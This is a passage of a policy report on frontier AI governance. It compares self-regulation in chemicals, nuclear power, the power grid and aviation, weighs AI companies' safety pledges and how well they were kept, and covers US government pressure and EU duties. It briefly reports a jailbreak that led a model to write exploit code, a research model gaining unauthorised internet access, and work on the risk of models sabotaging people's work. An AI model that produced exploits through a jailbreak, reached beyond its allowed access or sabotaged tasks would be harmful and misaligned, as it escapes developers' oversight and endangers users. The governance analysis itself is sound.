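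*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a report by the US transport department's Office of Inspector General, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. Even so, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Its guidance did not deal properly with new technology in an existing aircraft model, and the MAX was legally a version of a plane first certified in 1967. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had just 47 employees, according to World of Aviation.

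There had been warnings about the delegated staff. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, recounts that FAA investigators had found Boeing employees representing the company's interests when they were supposed to represent the agency's. Boeing settled that and other cases in 2015 for $12 million, with up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement. Even the full $36 million would be less than 0.05 per cent of Boeing's gross profits from 2010 to 2015, which were more than $80 billion. The rules were binding, but detecting violations depended partly on Boeing's own staff, and the fine was trivial.

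Binding rules did make a difference. The Senate Commerce Committee cites FAA figures showing that US deaths per passenger on commercial flights fell by 95 per cent in the 20 years before 2018. Better engineering and training must account for some of this remarkable decline, but it happened in a supervised industry. Regulators could also ground the MAX once the danger was clear, and Congress changed the certification law in December 2020. But DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) concluded that those processes were still not effective.

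The argument for delegating safety checks to Boeing was much the same as the one Trump made for "self-policing" in AI, that the company understands its product better than any outsider does. Boeing did, which is why the FAA needed enough experts of its own to question what Boeing told it. But AI is much less regulated than aviation was. California's SB 53 requires no approval before a developer releases a model, so the developer has more control over the checking than Boeing had.

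### The cases compared

The table answers the opening section's five questions for each arrangement.

| Question | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Grid before 2005 | Grid after 2005 | Boeing and the FAA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who writes the rule? | The trade association; each firm sets its own targets | The institute, with help from utilities | Industry members, by vote | NERC drafts, FERC approves | The FAA |
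| Whom does it cover? | Members of the association | Every US nuclear utility | Nearly all power companies, by agreement | Power companies, by law | Any maker that wants a design certified |
| Who checks? | Each firm checks itself | Inspectors from the institute and other plants | Regional councils, unevenly | NERC and regional bodies, under FERC | Boeing staff acting for the FAA, and the FAA |
| What follows a breach? | Embarrassment; expulsion only in theory | A bad grade, peer pressure, costlier insurance, possible referral to the NRC | No penalty | Legal penalties | Fines, or loss of permission to fly |
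| Who can change or leave it? | The association can change it; firms can leave | Utilities can leave, but insurance would be a problem | Members can change it or leave | FERC must approve changes; companies cannot opt out | The FAA and Congress can change it; makers cannot opt out |

Who checked compliance seems to have mattered more than who wrote the rules. Industry wrote the standards for both INPO, in nuclear power, and Responsible Care, in chemicals, but only INPO's worked. The FAA wrote its own standards, and they failed when it relied too heavily on the manufacturer's account of the aircraft.

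### Do the conditions for success hold in AI?

In a later summary published by the Tuck School, King writes that effective programmes use the threat of regulation or pressure from outside groups to discipline their members, and that they need clear and impartial evaluation. The nuclear case suggests that self-regulation also works better when an industry has few companies and all of them suffer when one fails.

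Frontier AI has few companies. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, expects a self-regulatory body for the field to have perhaps a dozen members, fewer than INPO's 27. Members of such a small group can watch one another closely, but each also has a great deal of influence over the body meant to discipline it, which is why Thomas wants independent directors and a government agency willing to step in. Thomas also notes that xAI does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's existing body, and INPO's difficulty with reactor startups suggests that later entrants may not join either.

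AI developers only partly share one another's fate. Nuclear executives believe one accident could sink every company, and they have reason to. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan halted an expected revival of nuclear power in the United States and hastened its end in Germany. A serious AI accident could likewise bring strict laws for every developer. But a developer's customers can move to a rival the next day, so one company's accident might also benefit its competitors.

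Even where companies share a fate, this can weaken each one's incentive to prevent failures. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the whole industry often suffers when one firm fails, which tempts each firm to leave the effort to others. King and Lenox add that an industry can protect a shared reputation by influencing public opinion instead of reducing the danger.

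Self-regulation in AI lacks effective penalties. Expulsion from the Frontier Model Forum would do a developer little harm, because it can buy insurance and sell its models without being a member. Stronger penalties might run into the antitrust limits that affected the chemical industry, unless a law made an exception.

Public authorities in California and the European Union have some power to step in if AI self-regulation fails, though less than in nuclear power. INPO took its findings to a federal regulator with the power to shut the operation down. An American AI industry body that found a member hiding a dangerous model could not do the same, because federal review of AI in the United States is voluntary.

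Without that regulator, an AI industry body would also have a weaker case for secrecy. INPO keeps its grades confidential, which probably makes operators more candid with its inspectors. The public can tolerate this because the NRC inspects the same plants and can see INPO's reports. If an AI body kept its findings equally private and no public inspector checked the same companies, people would have to rely on the industry's own assurances that it was safe.

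## What have AI companies promised since 2023, and have they kept it?

AI companies have made most of their joint safety promises at the request of governments, often at a summit or a White House meeting. The promises were broad at first, but some later ones cover particular documents, staff and dates. Most leading developers have tested their models and published at least some of the results, but some have missed or weakened promises that would have slowed them down.

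### What the main pledges require

Seven companies made eight commitments at the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024, bringing the total to 16 companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 points that an outsider could check.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Points |
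| --- | --- | --- |
| Red-teaming | Have staff and outsiders attack a model to find dangers, such as help with biological weapons or hacking | 3 |
| Information sharing | Exchange information about risks with governments and other companies | 4 |
| Model-weight security | Protect unreleased weights from theft, including by insiders | 3 |
| Outside reports of flaws | Reward people who find and report vulnerabilities | 2 |
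| Content labelling | Develop watermarks and other ways to identify AI-made sound and images | 4 |
| Public reporting | Publish each model's capabilities, limits and safety tests | 7 |
| Research on social risks | Support safety teams, safety research, privacy and the protection of children | 4 |
| Social benefit | Support work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and teach people about AI | 3 |

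A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

The commitments set no deadlines, and the White House created no way to monitor what the companies did. The July round covered models more powerful than any then on the market. The September round changed this to any model more powerful than the signatory's own best, so the commitments would still apply to a company far behind the leaders when it built its next major model. Wang and colleagues note that President Biden's executive order on AI was later rescinded, but the commitments his administration had requested were not undone.

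At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including several from Asia and the Middle East, made more exact promises. Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British government published, each company would set a threshold at which a model's risks became intolerable and explain how it would stay below it. It would publish this safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its threshold, a commitment that could cost it far more than anything in the 2023 list.

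The Joint Commitment of September 2026 has four layers: controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). The controls should track what a model can do and its alignment, meaning how far it pursues the goals its developer intended. Staff should have enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems. xAI, which never signed the 2023 commitments, is one of the six signatories.

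The September text had no dates. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that "this is a start", as Duball reported. In October the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The dates came on 3 December, after the task force met the companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

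- **By 31 December 2026**, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical controls.
- **By 31 January 2027**, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

SpaceX, which acquired xAI earlier in 2026, replaces xAI on the December list. The pledges are still voluntary, and the companies set no date for the auditors to finish their work. A company can also hire its auditor a month before it writes its own minimum standards for the auditor to check. The first deadline is the end of December, so it is too early to say whether the companies have kept these promises.

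The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026 are much less demanding. King Charles III gathered AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland in September. The Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts policy discussions, then ran the confidential talks that produced the ten principles. Under them, AI should serve people and the environment, its benefits should be shared fairly, and humans should keep responsibility for the most consequential decisions, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). The principles also call for prudence with the most advanced AI.

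It is not entirely clear who has promised to follow the Dumfries House Principles. *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026), in the Ghanaian newspaper the New Statesman, reports that Nvidia, Google and Microsoft agreed to them, but the Ditchley Foundation names these companies, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, as contributors to their development. It presents the principles as values and limits that people can use to judge their choices. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles but said that engineers still had to turn them into practice, for example by making clear who is accountable at each stage of a system's life. Until someone does that, an outsider would struggle to show that a company had broken a promise to be prudent.

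### What the companies disclosed about the 2023 promises

Wang and colleagues looked for public evidence that the 16 companies had carried out the White House commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 points, with wording taken directly from the text. The commitment on social risks, for example, became four questions, including whether the company took steps to protect children. A company scored one on a point if its own documents showed that it had done what the text described, and zero otherwise, giving 480 scores in total. The researchers read blog posts, technical reports, product policies and safety frameworks, and used an AI search tool to find more. They counted only what the companies had disclosed by 31 December 2024.

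The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent (25 of the 30 points), and Apple came last with 13 per cent (four points). On six of the eight commitments, at least one company earned full marks, so most of the list was achievable. On five of them, at least one company earned nothing.

Early signatories tended to score higher. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon all signed in July 2023, and they took the top six places with at least 60 per cent each. Inflection was the only July signatory outside the top six. Given the overall average, the ten companies outside the top six averaged at most about 47 per cent.

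This gap does not show that signing early made a company more careful. The top six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum. They include the largest developers, which had more models to report on and more outsiders watching them. Apple had only five months between signing and the cut-off date.

The companies scored worst on model-weight security, averaging 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Each company could earn up to three points, and the other five earned about eight in total.

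The study measures disclosure, so it does not show that most of these companies left their models unguarded. A company that protects its weights well but publishes nothing about it scores zero. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, security concerns may lead a company to keep its methods private, and only the commitment on public reporting required the companies to publish anything. Some signatories largely do not develop their own models. Meta had released the weights of its main models for anyone to download, so it had fewer secret weights to protect.

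The method can also overstate how well a company kept its promises. The researchers excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so a company could earn a point for a practice it described in public but carried out badly. They did this partly for fairness, so that every company could control its own score. A high score also doesn't show that the promise changed anything, since the company may have planned the same work anyway.

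Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges state what evidence would show they were kept, fit each company's role, and let the public verify the results. For example, they suggest that companies publish a report on each commitment six months after signing. The Joint Commitment now has five dated steps, which make it easier to check than the 2023 text, but none of them involves publishing the auditor's findings.

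### How outsiders grade safety frameworks and practice

Sixteen companies promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework, and others joined afterwards, but only twelve had published one by late 2025. Some of the twelve were late. xAI, for example, produced a draft in February 2025 that applied only to future models, then missed its own May deadline for a final version, which it published in August.

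Having a framework fulfils only part of the Seoul promise. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, and the results ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent, so the low scores partly reflect a standard that no developer had tried to meet. The companies also generally did not specify the capabilities at which they would pause development. This gap, one of the most common, is harder to excuse because they had promised at Seoul to stop if they could not control the risk.

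The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group that campaigns for tighter control of AI, grades companies more broadly in its *AI Safety Index*. The December 2025 edition covered eight companies and 35 indicators. The institute collected evidence from public sources and a questionnaire sent to the companies, and a panel of outside experts graded each company in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba received grades in the D range.

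These grades depend on the panel's judgement, and the institute chose indicators that reflect its own view of the dangers. But experts can consider how well a company does something, which a score of one or zero cannot record. Meta, for example, was among the top six companies for disclosure under the White House commitments but received a D for its safety practices a year later. A company can do much of what it promised in 2023 and still, in the panel's view, manage severe risks poorly.

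### What happened when promises became expensive

In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. In May 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded the team, *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received that share. Computing power was scarce, and any given to the team could not be used for products.

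Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to the public in March 2025 but did not publish a safety document for it until weeks later. That August, *TIME* reported that sixty British parliamentarians had signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting them. The commitments require transparency but do not require a safety document on the day of release, so both sides could claim to be right.

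Anthropic made one of the most demanding promises of any developer. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed it to stop training or releasing more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that a new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, so it released the model with the stricter safeguards its policy called for, including filters to block dangerous requests.

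In February 2026 Anthropic published a third version of the policy that dropped the promise to stop unilaterally. The company said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. It also said that one company probably could not put in place some of the safeguards the old policy would have required for more capable models, such as security against theft by a hostile state. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping while its competitors continued.

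The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company now publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a risk report that outsiders review in some circumstances. *TIME* reported that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

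Anthropic's position resembles that of the careful firm in the two-firm game, which loses business to a careless rival. It argues reasonably that one company can achieve little by stopping. But the same argument would apply to almost any costly promise made in a competitive industry, and competitive pressure was the main reason for wanting such a promise. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has also allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protection, provided that OpenAI says so publicly.

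Much now depends on whether the risk reports are accurate. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, judged in November 2026 that Anthropic's August report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's own progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster.

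The pace matters because Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In a securities filing on 10 November, the company told investors that it had met this threshold, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Anthropic deserves some credit for giving METR the access it used to expose the problem, but it also decided how much of the evidence the public could see. A risk report without a well-informed outside reviewer would have left the August account unchallenged.

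Companies have sometimes published more than the law required. In October 2025, before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic released a report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work, along with METR's review. State and European laws now require some disclosure, so later reports are weaker evidence of voluntary restraint.

OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 are the strongest examples of a developer delaying its work for safety. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results, *Axios* reported. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI described the second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), along with new controls that include a system for halting a model's output within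 35 seconds of an order.

Both pauses came after something had gone wrong. According to a *New York Times* report that Duball summarises, OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the July incident, and executives sent emails calling for faster testing. The testing then went ahead without adequate security checks.

### Does cost explain which promises lasted?

Cost explains a good part of this record. The leading developers have mostly kept promises that need some staff time and a published document, such as red-teaming a model and reporting the results. They have been less reliable about promises that would require them to give up computing power or stop building their next model. OpenAI reportedly never delivered the computing power it promised, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop. The compliance condition, C ≤ p × F + L, predicts this pattern, because without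 a fine, only the other losses, L, give a company a reason to comply.

xAI and Google were late with safety documents that would have taken little effort to publish on time. The delay probably lost them little business, since few customers would leave over a missing safety document. Companies can break even easy promises when nobody penalizes them for it, which is a reason to give even simple reporting duties a deadline and a penalty.

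OpenAI went ahead with its pauses even though they were expensive. By then it had much more to lose from another failure, because the July incident had drawn a lawsuit and White House attention. Anthropic likewise warned potential investors in 2026 that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to Duball. Even so, the most visible restraint came only after an incident had shown the danger.

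Outside pressure only partly explains which promises companies keep. Anthropic added stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 without a public disaster forcing it to, probably in part because its leaders were concerned about weapons. The company could also keep selling the model with those safeguards in place. A promise to halt development allows no such compromise, which may be why that was the promise Anthropic gave up.

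The record is also biased towards promises that outsiders can check. Anyone can see that a framework is late, but much of the 2023 text is so vague that a breach is hard to show. Precise promises may therefore look less reliable than vague ones just because breaches are easier to spot.

By this standard, the first steps under the Joint Commitment require little of a large developer, which can hire an auditor and form a safety team without delaying a product. The harder decision would come if the auditor found a serious fault shortly before a major release. None of the steps due by the end of January commits a company to delay the release until it has fixed the fault.

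## Can government pressure do the work of a law?

In June 2026 the US government got Anthropic to withdraw two models and OpenAI to hold back a third, although no federal law required developers to seek approval before a release. Company promises had never given officials that much influence over a launch. The government relied on voluntary agreements, informal requests and a power Congress had created to control exports.

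### From testing agreements to an unpublished framework

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would evaluate their models before and after public release. The department had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

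President Trump then considered going further. The Next Web describes a draft executive order with a mandatory 90-day review before release. Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May over concerns that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology". Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, made the review voluntary and limited it to 30 days.

The review is about hacking. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers that submit such a model can help choose the trusted partners that receive it next. The order bars mandatory licensing, preclearance and permits.

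Ten days later the government used a different power, export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad and to foreign nationals inside the United States. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected organisations working on cyber defence. On 12 June the Commerce Department placed both under export controls. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known US use of export control powers of its kind. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern and barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched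 both models off for everyone.

The concern was a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was routine defensive work. The company still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reports that the classifier blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time.

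On 26 June the government let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), that exporting the models no longer required a licence.

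OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 during the dispute. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. McNeal (2026) reports in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The general release followed on 9 July.

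The administration finished the voluntary framework required by the June order by its deadline of 1 August. Officials went through it with companies at the White House on 4 August but did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, gives some of the reported contents:

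- The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but it does not clearly define either condition.
- Companies submit a model when it is as close as possible to launch, and officials from several parts of the administration review it.
- The model stays in a high-security environment during the review, and the company's own employees have limited access to it.

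The public has learned little about how the framework has worked since. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* that OpenAI began releasing the model in phases on 3 September. Outsiders could not check the release against the framework because they had not seen its rules. The text was still unpublished a week later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. At the end of September the administration obtained the Joint Commitment, which Duball took as a sign that the country would stick to self-regulation.

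### How a request gains force

A voluntary scheme is harder to refuse when the government behind it has other powers over the company. Even if officials make no threat, a developer may cooperate because it believes that refusing would make an export order, a lost contract or a stricter law more likely. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that the leading companies saw a need to work with the government "to avoid more draconian steps".

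Anthropic had already faced one such power when the Pentagon designated it a "supply-chain risk". The company called this retaliation for its refusal to relax limits on certain military uses of its models. In March a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the designation and an order to end all government use of Anthropic's products. The government appealed.

In the compliance condition, C ≤ p × F + L, these powers take the place of a fine. But the government might also use them against a company that cooperates, so the company has to compare the two risks. If it considers only the sanction, it cooperates when

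C ≤ (q − r) × S

where C is the cost of cooperating, S is the loss from a sanction, q is the chance of a sanction if the company refuses, and r is the chance if it cooperates. Suppose that a delay costs 20 and a forced suspension costs 60. If the chance of suspension is 50 per cent after a refusal and 10 per cent after cooperation, cooperating saves an expected 24 and is worth the delay. If cooperative companies still face a 30 per cent chance, cooperating saves only 12, and the company does better to refuse. Arbitrary use of a power can therefore weaken the pressure it creates.

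Anthropic's experience suggests that r was well above zero. Anthropic had let the US government and others test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and the export order came three days after the launch. The order is therefore weak evidence that the administration punishes companies for refusing review, but every developer learned from it how large S could be.

OpenAI's preview began two weeks after the order. The company said it did not want government access reviews to become the long-term default, which suggests it would have preferred an ordinary launch. The timing makes it plausible that OpenAI acted out of fear of a similar order, but it may also have wanted good relations with a government that buys its services.

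### The charge of licensing without a statute

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. In its view, the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. Those are the functions of a licensing system, which Congress has not explicitly authorised. Nolan reports that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, similarly complained of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Lutnick's words support them. According to the email company Paubox, he wrote that Commerce had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

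The order's bar on licensing only stops officials from using the section on model review as authority for a licensing system. Another clause preserves the powers that agencies have under other laws, including export control. The administration could therefore require a licence to export Fable ten days after the order without breaching its text, although the Center sees a stark contradiction between the export controls and the bar. Any developer that had read the bar as a promise of free release still had reason to feel misled.

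The comparison with licensing is also incomplete. A licensing system usually requires everyone in a category to get permission before acting. Anthropic launched Fable without a licence, and the June order would not have made it illegal for OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 as planned. In practice, the government could recall models and had a good deal of informal influence over launches.

Both the Center and Anthropic accept that a government may need to stop a dangerous model. The Center allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it objects to one president holding such a power without disclosure, court review or a role for Congress. It gives the hypothetical example of a president who holds back one company's model while clearing a rival's in which the president's family has invested. Anthropic wants a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in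 technical facts", with the same rules for every frontier developer.

The administration defends its approach as fast and flexible. In the order, it promises not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", and the Federation of American Scientists attributes the 30-day limit to a fear that a longer review would slow American companies down. The events of June partly support this defence. The export controls lasted 18 days and OpenAI's limited preview lasted 13, both much shorter than the 90-day review in the rejected draft. The administration also wrote its framework in two months, whereas Congress took almost two years after the 2003 blackout to make electricity standards enforceable.

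Speed does not explain the secrecy, since publishing a finished document takes almost no time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean officials would broadcast them to everyone. The official asserted a right to withhold the framework without giving a reason.

### How the arrangement compares with a law

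A developer cannot easily plan around a classified threshold that officials share only "as appropriate". The standard for lifting the export controls was also unclear. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said the government had worked to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, which is a much broader aim than fixing one jailbreak. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official quoted by Paubox, warned of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

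Anthropic is drafting a more predictable standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four points: how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score low on the first point. But the government would not have to use the standard.

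The export order applied to one company. Anthropic tested eight other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that all could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result, but if the result is right, the government restricted one company's product for a capability that its competitors' products also had.

Smaller developers had less chance to influence the August framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. Accounts of the 4 August meeting differ. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists various smaller companies among the attendees, while Nolan's source said that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that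 open-source developers were largely absent from the preview.

The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Their developers avoid a review, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved. The excluded models include the Chinese ones that, according to Nolan, worry Washington most.

**Appeal to a court.** The March injunction shows that a judge can restrain the government when a company challenges a formal decision. OpenAI agreed to a request, so it had no order to challenge. Executive Order 14409 also states that it creates no right enforceable against the government. Anthropic did have an order to contest, but it negotiated and was back in business within three weeks. A lawsuit could easily have taken longer, so a company in that position has good reason to comply even if it thinks officials are wrong.

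In June, officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration implemented the order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The public therefore can't see the rules or the review results.

In a letter on 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen, a consumer group on the left, to Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts for security, but argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models and disadvantage smaller and open-source developers. Publishing the general procedure while keeping the hacking tests classified would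 meet most of these objections, and it is hard to see how this would weaken security.

Pressure that rests on an executive order may not outlast a change of government, because a president can revoke the order in a day. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The next president could do the same to Executive Order 14409. The testing agreements have lasted better. OpenAI and Anthropic first signed theirs under Biden, and Trump's officials renegotiated them instead of ending them. The agreements survived because the new administration found them useful, but a later one might not.

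### What the pressure achieved

Government pressure produced several results that earlier pledges had not. Five leading developers now have agreements that let a public body test their models before release. CAISI tested Fable's old and new safeguards. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. OpenAI kept a finished model from most customers for almost two weeks in a highly competitive market, a commercial sacrifice that voluntary promises have rarely produced.

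It is less clear that anyone became safer. The new classifier closed one loophole, which Anthropic says had exposed no dangerous ability, and it now blocks more harmless coding requests. The export order affected the NSA and other organisations that used Mythos to find and repair flaws in their own systems. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, complained to Nextgov that the controls restricted only the organisations that badly needed to test their defences.

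The review is also narrow. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but had only modest hacking ability might never meet the order's definition of a covered frontier model. The Congressional Research Service warns of further gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. Because companies submit models that are nearly ready for launch, the review also comes too late to prevent harm a model causes during training or testing.

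## What do the binding laws now require of frontier developers?

California law has required large frontier developers to follow their own safety frameworks since 1 January 2026. The European Union (EU) has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and New York and Illinois have passed laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. Unlike the federal review framework of August 2026, these rules are public and apply to every developer that meets their thresholds.

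Much of what the binding laws require comes from voluntary practice. California's legislators noted in SB 53 that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes, found that the state bills closest to existing industry practice became law and the strictest ones failed.

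### The EU's duties on models

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems, such as chatbots and hiring tools, separately from the general-purpose models they run on. It applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Act therefore covers an American developer that sells access to its model in France.

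Article 53 gives every provider of a general-purpose model four duties:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk, meaning its capabilities could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes such a risk if training the model took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also classify a model below that threshold as a systemic risk. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of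 meeting the threshold, but can argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of these models. They must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. The duty to mitigate goes further than anything in the state laws because it does not depend on what the company has promised. A developer could fully follow its own safety framework and still break EU law if the framework left a serious risk in place.

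These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents and run its own tests on a model. The Commission can also require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

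### The code of practice

Words such as "adequate" and "mitigate" give developers little practical guidance. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, is more specific. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. Meta declined to sign in 2025 and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, but both must still comply with the Act and show that they do in some other way.

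Under the safety chapter, a developer writes a framework that sorts risks into tiers and states when a risk is acceptable. The developer must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. By the time it releases a model, it gives the AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has looked for a qualified evaluator and found none.

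Under the code, a developer has two days to make a first report of a serious incident if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

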